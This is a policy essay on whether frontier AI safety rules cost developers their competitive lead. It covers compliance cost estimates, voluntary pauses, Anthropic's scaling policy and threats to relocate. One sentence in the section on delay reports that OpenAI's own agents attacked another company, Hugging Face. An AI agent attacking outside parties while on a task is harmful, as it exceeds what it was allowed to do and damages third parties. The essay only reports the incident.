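When a rival is close behind, a lead is easier to lose but also worth less, because the rival would soon catch up even if nobody regulated anything. Abiri puts AI advantages at months rather than decades, and says the case for deregulation needs a durable lead, one that a burst of speed can create and rivals can't quickly close. The best reply is that a few months might be decisive if AI systems began to do most of the work of building their successors. But anyone who relies on that reply should also expect k to be large, since very fast progress would leave little time to find and fix dangerous faults.

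The claim that the rival is unregulated is also doubtful. Abiri notes that China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, including security assessments before release. These rules are partly about political content, so they may do little to prevent the accidents that concern American or European lawmakers. But they still take up developers' time, which is what matters for g.

Most frontier AI rules in the EU and the American states are market-access rules, which apply to companies selling there wherever they are based. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) argue in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that a company is more likely to comply with such rules than to leave if the market is large, if customers will keep buying when compliance makes a product more expensive or slightly worse, and if separate versions for different markets are expensive to maintain. They therefore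 expected big American companies to sell some EU-compliant products outside Europe too.

A market-access rule removes the advantage of being based elsewhere, at least among companies competing for the same customers. But it doesn't cover a Chinese developer that sells only in China, or a military laboratory that sells nothing. So it addresses the fear of losing business to foreign competitors better than the fear of losing a contest for military power.

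Even if a rule met every condition on the list, the country might still be right to adopt it. Abiri's last requirement is that reaching the frontier first adds more security than fast, lightly governed development takes away. This is the same comparison as that of g with k.

### Could a safety rule make developers more competitive?

So far g has been positive, on the assumption that a rule is a burden. The economists Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde questioned that assumption for environmental rules in 1995. They argued that a well-designed rule can push firms to find better methods, and that the savings can offset some of the cost of complying or even exceed it. If this Porter hypothesis held for AI, g could be negative, and a country would then gain from its rule even if no other country had one.

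A duty to report incidents might help a developer find faults sooner, and tests that outsiders trust might persuade a cautious hospital to buy its product. Economists object that a company would do these things without a law if they were profitable. The usual reply is that some benefits, such as public trust, go to the whole industry, so no single company has enough reason to pay for them.

Abiri, who favours stronger regulation, has collected mixed evidence for the hypothesis. In 2017, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed research on environmental rules and concluded that the rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could lead to innovation in cleaner technologies. This is good evidence that rules needn't ruin an industry, but weaker evidence that they pay for themselves.

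Abiri also cites a 2018 meta-analysis by Mark Cohen and Adeline Tubb, which pools the results of many earlier studies. He writes in his main text that it confirms environmental rules consistently drive innovation, but in a footnote that it shows strict, flexible rules typically raise productivity. Those are different findings, since a firm can invent more and still produce less per hour of work.

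His other cases are easier to picture but harder to apply to frontier AI. He credits California's zero-emission vehicle mandate for Tesla's rise, but that mandate directly created demand for a product, and the main winner was a newcomer. A rule about catastrophic risk doesn't create buyers for frontier models in the same way.

Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which firms test new products under supervision. Abiri reports that funding for participants rose by 15%, and that firms that completed the tests attracted 6.6 times more investment than their peers. The size of the gap between these figures suggests that the larger one mostly reflects which firms were admitted and finished. A sandbox is also a form of help that firms apply for, whereas a binding rule imposes a duty backed by fines.

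Congress reformed US drug approval from 1992 onwards, and the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. The regulator had better funding and fixed deadlines but kept its power to refuse a drug. So the same legal duty can cause a much longer or shorter delay depending on how well the regulator is run. But this compares a slow regulator with a faster one, and ten months would still be a very long wait for an AI developer.

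The Porter evidence is reason to doubt any claim that safety rules must slow developers, but not enough to promise that an AI rule will speed them up. Lawmakers would do better to design a rule assuming it will have some cost.

### Why the race also weakens voluntary pledges

If competition is a reason for a country not to bind itself, it is also a reason for a company not to. This is a problem for governments that offer voluntary commitments instead of laws. A company that makes a costly commitment falls behind rivals that don't, just as the leader in the race model falls behind when a rule covers only the leader.

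Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest case. When Anthropic published it in September 2023, no other AI company had issued a similar safety framework, and eleven later did. Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. It dropped the pause commitment in February 2026.

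Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

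Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models powerful enough to produce two years of AI progress, at the recent pace, in one year. It will delay if it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level can show that they have contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic can't yet match them. According to the theory, caution brings little competitive disadvantage in these situations because either the runner-up is far behind or everyone else is being careful too.

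Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) attributed the change to two problems: tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and the strictest security standard it had considered was beyond what any company could currently achieve. Williams and Freund add in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit it had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger a pause.

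The old promise was also weaker than it looked. From its second version, the policy had a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival reached a threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund say the real change is in the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards that it could weaken if rivals fell short, but now it starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. It kept its existing safeguards.

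In the blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reported that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word by making the change, and asked why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't. Williams and Freund criticized the change at first, but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse.

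Some have argued that Anthropic's own logic should lead it to push harder for regulation, and I think they're right. A national law can bind all domestic developers, so none gains by being less careful than the others, and American developers are among each other's closest rivals. The law wouldn't bind every foreign rival, which is why Anthropic's policy also asks countries to harmonise their rules.

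Competition doesn't rule out all restraint. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained models for research on their successors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delays were costly, though Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares jumped on the news.

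A rise in the share price is weak evidence of whether Anthropic will lose technical ground. Other leading developers had also backed a coordinated slowdown in September, so Amodei may have expected them to slow down too, but he didn't want to rely on that. In the essay announcing the pause, he called for mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations, which would place some of the same burden on his rivals.

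## How much do frontier safety rules cost the companies they cover?

A safety rule can make a country lose its lead only if it burdens developers enough to slow them down. The burden can be staff time, fees for outside auditors and testers, or delay in training or releasing a model. Most published estimates count only staff time, and nearly all concern other kinds of law. No sound estimate exists yet for SB 53, the final RAISE Act, the Illinois law or the EU's Code of Practice. The existing figures can set rough limits on the burden, but only after a look at how they were calculated.

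### The European estimates

The best-known numbers come from the early debate over the EU AI Act. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated the cost of five planned requirements for high-risk systems on behalf of the European Commission. They listed the activities each requirement would involve, then used standard tables from Germany's Federal Statistical Office to estimate how long the work would take for an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop.

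The total came to €29,277, or about 17% of the development cost. The most expensive requirements were accuracy and robustness (€10,733) and human oversight (€7,764). Renda and colleagues then cut the 2025 figure by about 36%, reasoning that companies would do some of this work without a law and would get faster with practice. Assuming that 10% of AI systems would count as high-risk, they put the yearly cost to the global industry at €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion.

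Certification is a separate cost, estimated at €16,800 to €23,000 for one product. A company without a quality management system (documented procedures for keeping its products up to standard) would also pay an estimated €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it.

Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, an affiliate of the Washington think tank ITIF, soon made headlines with a much larger figure. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, he also claimed that the Act would cut AI investment by almost 20% and cost a small business up to €400,000 for one high-risk product.

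Mueller had started from the 2021 study, and CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led it, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). CEPS said that he had probably applied the 17% to all AI investment, although the main duties covered only high-risk systems, and that he had ignored the work companies would do anyway. It thought the €400,000 was the highest set-up cost of a quality management system plus a year's maintenance, which a company with an existing system wouldn't have to pay in full.

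If 10% of spending falls under the rules, the €31 billion estimate drops to about €3 billion, and the 36% reduction lowers it to €2 billion over five years.

Mueller had already defended his figure in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), a few weeks before CEPS objected. He said the dispute depended on how many systems would count as high-risk. He also defended including the cost of quality management systems, which Commission staff had left out because they believed most AI companies already had them. His point about the number of systems was fair, since the 10% share was a guess. But the Commission expected between 5% and 15%, and even 15% would put his total below €5 billion.

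Renda and colleagues may still have estimated too low. They left out the cost of outside legal advice and called the whole exercise tentative. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, the same German statistical office estimated in 2024 that a high-risk system would cost about $600,000 to bring into compliance and another $100,000 a year. That is more than the 2021 figures for one product, even with certification and a new quality management system included.

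None of these numbers applies to frontier developers. Applying 17% to a model that costs $100 million to train would give a compliance cost of $17 million, but the time needed to write a risk report doesn't grow in proportion to the cost of training. The 2021 study also predates the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

### American estimates of staff time

The official US compliance estimate closest to frontier AI is for a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. Developers of advanced models would have reported to the department every quarter and answered follow-up questions within 30 days. The department estimated that this would take at most 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. That is about 333 hours per company if the rule covered 15, or 1,000 if it covered only five.

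Industry groups told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. To check official figures like this one, Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours their company would need. Rinehart, who works at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, did the same for two California privacy rules.

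| Rule | Official estimate, first-year hours | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Commerce Department frontier reporting | 333 | 280 | Claude 1,140; Grok 380 |

The chatbot estimates only partly support Rinehart's conclusion that officials systematically underestimate compliance costs. The chatbots gave much higher figures than California for the work in later years. But for the frontier rule, one chatbot's estimate was below the official figure, one was slightly above it and one was more than three times as high.

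The method is also weak. The three chatbots had no timesheets from companies that have complied, and they come from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which the frontier rules target. Rinehart himself called the estimates "heroic" and not definitive. His better evidence is a 2018 review by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that agencies often relied on their analysts' personal judgment to estimate burdens and erred in both directions. One agency had underestimated a burden by as much as $270 million, and another had overestimated one by more than 12 million hours.

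Three months later, Rinehart (2025) used the same method to estimate the cost of the RAISE Act in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*. His is the only published estimate for any of the frontier laws. He reported that compliance would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. He took the wide range as a sign that the law's cost was unpredictable, but even his highest figure is less than two people's full-time work for a year.

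The *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, a Claude answer posted by a user, shows how rough compliance estimates can be. Claude split the draft law into eight duties and estimated a total of 2,100 to 2,800 hours for the first year, but its figures for the eight duties add up to only 1,900 to 2,600. For later years it estimated a total of 1,200 to 1,600 hours, but the figures add up to 800 to 1,115.

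Both estimates are also based on an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act. About a quarter of the first-year hours in the posted answer go to annual audits and whistleblower protections, which the final act doesn't require. Governor Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The remaining work is mostly writing and filing. Large developers have to review their safety frameworks every year and publish any significant change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days. California also requires a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from models that a company uses internally. Gluck notes that developers can put the required model reports in the system cards they already publish. CSIS likewise finds that the state bills that became law are modest and mirror industry practice.

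A published safety framework costs a company more when a state can sue over it, because lawyers will want to read each sentence and engineers will need to keep proof that the company followed it. No estimate covers this added cost, which could easily exceed the cost of drafting the framework.

### Meta's 590,000 hours

ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* claims that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours on the EU's Digital Markets Act. ITIF equates this to 355 engineers spending a year on "compliance documentation rather than product", and says they could have been building frontier models or making AI safer.

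ITIF's figure of 355 engineers is based on Meta's own data. In its first compliance report under the law, Meta (2024) reported more than 590,000 hours of engineering and technical work, and more than 11,000 employees who had contributed in some way. But Meta spread the work over two years, so the figure works out to about 180 engineers a year.

The Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest online platforms, forced Meta to change its products, so the work was not mainly paperwork. Engineers had to write and test software to let people keep their Facebook and Instagram data separate, offer a paid version without advertising, prepare WhatsApp and Messenger to exchange messages with rival apps, and let users send copies of their data to other services every day.

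No enacted frontier law requires anything similar, so Meta's hours are a poor guide to the cost of publishing a safety framework. They are more useful for judging what might happen if a safety law forced developers to rebuild their systems. The vetoed SB 1047 might have done that through its shutdown duty, which the law firm ZwillGen lists among the stricter requirements that SB 53 leaves out.

An industry estimate for the EU's digital rules as a whole has a similar problem. *New Study Finds EU Digital Regulations Cost U.S. Companies* (2025), from CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, puts the cost at up to $97.6 billion a year. Only $2.2 billion of that is compliance cost. The total also includes lost revenue, and the rules aren't about frontier safety.

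### A worked example

Without a sound estimate, the best check is to assume a generous number of staff and compare their cost with the company's revenue. Rinehart's sources put a contract cybersecurity consultant at $148 an hour, or about $300,000 for a 2,000-hour working year, which is the cost per person used in the table below. The $500 million column matters most because SB 53 applies its fullest duties only to developers with revenue above that amount.

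| Full-time staff | Yearly cost | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $5 billion | Share of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.06% | 0.015% |
| 50 | $15 million | 3% | 0.3% | 0.075% |
| 200 | $60 million | 12% | 1.2% | 0.3% |

Ten people would work 20,000 hours a year, about seven times the highest estimate for the RAISE draft. Two hundred people is slightly more than the number of engineers Meta needed each year for the Digital Markets Act. For the duties in the state laws, a figure near the top row is the most plausible, and any company subject to all of those duties can afford it.

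The burden is heavier if the work takes up the time of top AI researchers. At $1 million each, 50 researchers would cost a company with $500 million in revenue 10% of that revenue, and 200 would cost 40%. Salaries may understate the loss, since good safety researchers are scarce and filings take time away from testing models. A developer can limit the problem by giving the filings to lawyers and technical writers, but somebody who understands the model has to check them.

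The table's comparison with revenue may also understate the burden of a $15 million bill on a developer that spends more than it earns and relies on investors' money. The bill would still be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

The table counts every person as additional staff, but a company that already has a safety team should count only the people it hires or reassigns because of the law.

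### Audits and outside tests

The cost of outside checks is harder to estimate. Neither California nor New York requires any particular test, so the clearest new cost in the United States is the yearly audit that Illinois requires starting in 2028. Auditing a frontier developer's compliance with its own safety framework has no established price.

If ten specialists worked on the audit for three months, they would spend 5,000 hours in all. At $395 an hour, the rate Rinehart found for some contract software engineers, the fee would be about $2 million, or 0.4% of $500 million in revenue. The company's own staff would also have to gather documents and answer questions. In the posted Claude answer, this takes 300 to 400 hours in the first year, but that number is no better supported than the others.

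Audits could cost much more at first. Renda and colleagues found in 2021 that qualified certification bodies were in "extremely short supply", even for ordinary AI products. They warned that training, legal and equipment costs might keep small certifiers out of the market. The Illinois ban on auditors with a financial interest in the developer narrows the choice further.

Mandatory testing of the models themselves, which Amodei now wants, would cost more than an audit of paperwork, and the cost would depend on where the law let testers stop. The certifiers whom Renda and colleagues consulted considered it impossible to test software exhaustively. Companies can predict the cost if the law names the tests, but if it asks for "adequate" testing, they have to guess how much a regulator or a court will expect.

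### Who signed the EU code

The EU's Code of Practice contains more demanding safety duties than the American state laws but gives no cost figure. It says only that assessing and reducing the gravest risks "merits significant investment of time and resources".

By September 2026, the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* listed 21 companies that had signed in full, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Cohere. Mistral and Aleph Alpha also signed, although both had campaigned for looser rules in 2023. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not the ones on transparency and copyright.

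Meta refused to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026 either, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

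These choices are weaker evidence about cost than they seem. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. Signing therefore suggests that a company expects the code to be easier or safer than making its own case, but it doesn't prove that the underlying duties are cheap. Likewise, Meta's refusal doesn't show that they are unaffordable, and Kaplan's complaint was about legal risk, not staff. xAI's choice is the most informative because the one chapter it was willing to sign was the safety chapter, which is the closest to the frontier rules in this debate.

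### Delay

Delay is the burden that matters most to the race argument and the hardest to measure, because nobody can observe when a company would have released a model without the rule. But developers have voluntarily paused work in 2026, and those pauses give some idea of the scale.

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until August 28, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3. In November, Anthropic postponed early training for six weeks.

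Leading developers have accepted interruptions of two to six weeks when they thought the danger justified it, but that doesn't show that a safety rule would cause delays of that length. OpenAI acted after its own agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, in July, whereas a rule might apply when nothing has gone wrong. OpenAI also chose what to stop and when to restart, so its staff and chips could move to other work, while a regulator might impose a wait at a worse moment. Nobody outside OpenAI knows when Astra would have come out without the pause, which may have delayed the release by two weeks, by more, or not at all.

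The pauses are also hard to use as an argument against regulation, because a law requiring a company to stop would add no delay if the company would have stopped anyway. The law would add delay only for developers that would have carried on, or if it kept a company waiting after the company's own safeguards were ready.

The cost of a delay also depends more on a developer's size than the cost of paperwork does. Suppose a new model would raise a developer's sales by 20%, and the developer loses those extra sales while it waits. With revenue of $500 million a year, a two-week delay costs about $4 million and a six-week delay about $12 million, both less than the $15 million cost of 50 compliance staff at $300,000 each. With revenue of $20 billion, the same delays cost about $154 million and $462 million, or ten to thirty times the cost of those staff.

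The true loss could be smaller, because some customers would buy later, or larger, if a rival won them in the meantime. Either way, the biggest developers stand to lose much more from a mandatory waiting period than from the reporting duties now in force. That may be why companies cared about the length of the White House's review even though it was voluntary.

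## Have AI developers moved to escape safety rules, and could they?

A rule gives a developer a reason to move only if complying costs more than moving. Developers and their allies have warned several times since 2023 that companies would leave, so we can compare those warnings with what happened.

### The threat to leave Europe

On May 24, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company might leave the EU over new AI rules. "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating," he said. He said OpenAI would try to comply, but there were "technical limits to what's possible" (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*).

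Sam Altman objected to the draft AI Act's category of high-risk systems, which might have covered ChatGPT and GPT-4 as a whole. He supported other regulation, and eight days earlier had asked the US Congress for an agency that could license the most powerful AI systems and revoke the licences.

Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, replied that Europe's rules "cannot be bargained". Altman withdrew the threat two days after making it, writing that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023).

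OpenAI still operates in the EU and has signed the Code of Practice in full. But this doesn't prove that Altman was bluffing, because the rule he objected to changed before it took effect. He had told Reuters that the draft would be "overregulating" and that he had heard it was "going to get pulled back". In December 2023 the negotiators gave general-purpose models their own duties instead of treating them all as high-risk, so OpenAI never had to choose between complying with the draft and leaving.

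Altman was threatening to withdraw OpenAI's products from Europe, not to relocate the company, whose researchers would have kept working in San Francisco.

### SB 1047 and the veto

Relocation itself became an issue a year later in California, in the debate over SB 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that cost at least $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off the models they controlled.

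OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in an August 21 letter to Wiener. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote that the bill would slow innovation and "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". He also quoted Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress, who saw "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California.

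These are three separate predictions. Incorporating elsewhere matters least because it's a legal formality that many companies have already completed. OpenAI's for-profit arm, for example, is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in San Francisco. Altman had already threatened to withhold models in Europe. Only the departure of engineers and founders would have ended California's position as the centre of the industry, and Kwon offered no example or estimate to support that prediction. He didn't claim that OpenAI itself would leave.

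In most of his letter, Kwon argued instead that the federal government should regulate frontier models because chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security. He thought states would compete with federal agencies for the few people who understand these risks, a concern that doesn't depend on engineers leaving California.

Wiener replied that leaving would achieve nothing, because the bill applied to companies doing business in California wherever they had their headquarters. He added that the technology industry had also predicted that companies would leave over the state's privacy law, and that they hadn't. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* describes the bill's reach in the same way. The same rules would have covered an engineer's work at a rival in Texas if the rival sold to Californians.

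Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. He began his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his objections were to the bill's design. He thought a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions", as quoted by CFO Dive.

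Newsom objected that the bill covered too few models and too many uses. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. He also wrote that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

Neither of Newsom's objections depends on the claim that developers would relocate. But his opening line about the 32 companies suggests that he had competitiveness in mind, and Nancy Pelosi and other Californian members of Congress had urged him to veto the bill partly because it might harm the industry. Their lobbying may have mattered more than he admitted. Because he vetoed the bill, nobody found out whether engineers would have left.

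### SB 53 and OpenAI's promise to stay

The law that California did pass, Wiener's second bill, SB 53, is much milder. A committee analysis from the California Legislature (2025) lists changes made to the bill "to address opposition concerns". Legislators dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust a key definition by regulation.

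Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Some of the world's largest AI companies are still based in California. This is weak evidence against the claim that developers will relocate to escape safety rules, because a company has little reason to leave over a law that mostly requires documents it already writes.

In 2025, OpenAI's leaders discussed leaving California for a reason other than safety rules. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* attributes the discussions to the possibility that the state would obstruct the company's plan to become a for-profit business, which put $19 billion of funding at risk. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. Bisnow, a property news site, noted that the company had leased about 800,000 square feet of offices and was among the state's fastest-growing office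 tenants.

Leaving California might not have ended the state's review of OpenAI. The attorney general supervises charities incorporated elsewhere if they do business or hold assets in the state, and OpenAI's parent is a nonprofit. The company needed a settlement, which it signed on October 27, about a month after SB 53 became law.

In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed to keep the headquarters of both its nonprofit and its for-profit arm in California. In return, Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed not to object to its restructuring. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that he had secured "a commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California".

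The commitment is subject to the boards' duties under Delaware law, and OpenAI can still propose a move if it gives the attorney general 21 days' notice. I also wouldn't read much into the company's motives, since it made the promise in exchange for something worth billions. Still, a company that expected California's new safety law to become unbearable would have been reluctant to promise to stay. The memorandum also includes a plausible reason for staying, which is that OpenAI grew "in large part because California is its home", with access to talent and ideas.

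### Moves for other reasons

Some technology companies have left California, but not necessarily because of AI regulation. In July 2024, Elon Musk announced that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and the social network X to Texas. He blamed a new state law that barred school districts from requiring staff to tell parents about a child's change of gender identity. A month later, he said that California should probably pass SB 1047, an AI safety bill. His AI company, xAI, kept its offices in the San Francisco Bay Area at the time.

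Musk ran a frontier developer and was willing to move companies over state politics, yet he supported the strictest frontier AI bill then under consideration. His case doesn't prove that safety rules never drive anyone away, and he had his own quarrel with OpenAI.

A Californian developer can already train its models in other states without moving its staff. xAI put its first giant computing cluster in a disused factory in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, and OpenAI's Stargate project started in Abilene, Texas. Both companies wanted a lot of electricity quickly, and both projects began before California had any frontier safety law.

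If a developer leaves California in the next few years, its stated reason will need checking, because the company could easily blame a safety law for a move it would have made anyway. A move to Texas, for example, would also spare its employees a state income tax and might put it closer to its data centres.

### What a company would gain by moving

Most frontier AI rules apply to any company that sells in a territory, wherever the company is based, so a company that wants to escape them has to stop selling in that territory. Whether that makes sense depends on how much it sells there.

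Suppose a developer has $5 billion in yearly revenue and keeps half of each sale after the cost of serving the customer. Complying with a territory's rule costs it $15 million a year, enough to pay 50 staff $300,000 each.

| Share of revenue from the territory | Yearly sales there | Profit lost by leaving the market | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $500 million | $250 million | Comply |
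| 1% | $50 million | $25 million | Comply |
| 0.1% | $5 million | $2.5 million | Leave the market |

On these assumptions, the developer should stop selling in the territory when sales there fall below $30 million a year, or 0.6% of the developer's revenue. A small country that writes an unusual and expensive rule could lose access to a model. California, New York and the EU bring in far too much revenue for this to be likely unless the rule costs far more than those now in force.

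If a rule delays release, the company can also sell everywhere else first and enter the regulated market later, as long as the rule applies to release in that market and not to the company's whole operation.

Market access gives regulators much less leverage over models that a company never sells. A developer might keep its best system in-house and use it to write software or help design the next model. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operating in the state, so a model built and used only in a Texas laboratory would fall outside it. California requires large developers to report on the risks of internal use, but how far it could enforce that duty against work done wholly in another state is legally unsettled.

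Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and favours stronger regulation, says that state laws can apply, "with some limits", to companies that do business in California. He expects companies that sue to argue that the state is regulating beyond its borders. If courts agreed, companies would start to benefit from moving their laboratories out of the state.

This gap matters more as developers use AI to do AI research, because their most capable and possibly most dangerous models may be used internally for months before any customer sees them.

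### Could Washington stop a company from leaving?

If a developer wanted to leave the United States altogether, the federal government might forbid it. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that the president already has the powers to do so and would probably use them.

Redwood considers a company that wants to be free of US government leverage. Renting computing from an American cloud provider would leave that leverage in place, so the company would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property. The president could block this in two ways:

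- Under the Export Administration Regulations, the government controls exports of advanced chips, and physically moving a company's own chips abroad counts as an export.
- Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can freeze assets and block transactions with a foreign interest if he declares an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Redwood thinks this could cover bank transfers and model weights.

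Neither step needs a vote in Congress, and breaking either law is a crime that can lead to prison.

A secret move abroad looks hopeless. Smugglers usually move chips in batches of a few thousand, according to Redwood, whereas a frontier company would have to move millions, along with hundreds or thousands of staff. A company that abandoned its American assets and started again abroad would lose most of its computing power, its American investors and its access to any bank that does business in the United States. Chip makers depend on American equipment and software, so Washington could press them not to supply replacement chips.

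The political part of the argument is less certain, but events have supported it. Redwood notes that the AI Action Plan calls American dominance in AI a national security imperative, and that the Biden administration took a similar view. In June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its two newest models because of a flaw in the models' safeguards. Officials willing to do that would be unlikely to let the whole company leave the country.

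One objection is that a company could leave gradually. Over several years, it could build data centres abroad, hire researchers there, and move its best work out of reach before anyone treated this as a departure. Redwood replies that even a gradual move would provoke the government and that American banks and cloud providers would remain hard to replace. It also cites a Biden administration rule that required companies to keep at least half their computing in the United States.

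The government later rescinded that rule, however, so the example supports both sides. A single new data centre in Saudi Arabia looks like ordinary business, and the total may become alarming only after many are built. The reply applies better to a company that wants to escape American authority completely than to one that wants to run a few restricted experiments elsewhere.

Another objection is that the present administration has been fairly lenient about chip exports, but Redwood thinks it wouldn't be as lenient about a company's departure. Chip sales make money for American companies and can make other countries dependent on American technology, while losing a developer does neither. It is also easier for a government to tighten chip exports later than to make a company come back. I find this persuasive if a whole company leaves at once, but less so if it moves gradually, because each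 step would consist largely of chip exports that the administration already allows.

Courts could also limit these powers. They struck down Trump's tariffs, which relied on the same emergency act. Redwood considers that ruling "significantly different" because tariffs are taxes, not outright restrictions. But no court has yet ruled on a president's attempt to stop an AI company from emigrating.

Even if Redwood is right on every point, its conclusion that companies can't use relocation as a bargaining chip applies much better to federal rules than to state ones. Export controls don't restrict a move from San Francisco to Austin, and a president who dislikes California's laws might welcome one. California has to rely instead on companies wanting access to its market.

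### What factories and data centres did

Economists have for decades studied a similar claim about environmental rules, the "pollution haven" hypothesis that dirty industries move to places with weaker rules. Jaffe, Peterson, Portney and Stavins reviewed the American evidence in 1995 and found little sign that environmental regulation had greatly harmed manufacturers' competitiveness. Dechezleprêtre and Sato reached a similar conclusion in their 2017 review.

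Later studies with better methods did find some movement. Simple comparisons can hide the effect of a rule, because places with a lot of industry often regulate it more strictly. Levinson and Taylor (2008) accounted for this in studying American trade with Canada and Mexico, and found that the industries whose pollution-control costs rose most also had the largest relative increases in net imports.

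Greenstone (2002) compared American counties that faced strict rules under the Clean Air Act with counties that didn't. Over the law's first 15 years, the strictly regulated counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others. Part of that figure is probably relocation within the United States rather than a national loss, because when a factory moved from a strictly regulated county to a less regulated one, the comparison counted both the loss and the gain.

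Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005) help explain the small average effects. The industries that pollute most tend to be hard to move because they have heavy plants or high transport costs. Regulation had a larger effect on trade in industries that could move easily.

An AI developer that moves out of California still has to meet the state's rules to sell there. AI developers may therefore not behave like the mobile industries in the pollution studies, even though a trained model is a file and engineers can work almost anywhere. Air pollution rules apply where the factory is, so a steelmaker that moves can sell to its old customers without meeting its old county's standard. The pollution studies are a better guide to AI rules that apply to a place, such as limits on what may happen inside a laboratory or a data centre.

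Local costs do affect where companies build data centres. Virginia has the world's largest concentration of them and exempts their equipment from sales tax. The state legislature's auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies that received the exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. The exact figure is uncertain, since it depends on what would otherwise have happened, but a large effect is plausible because companies can choose among many states.

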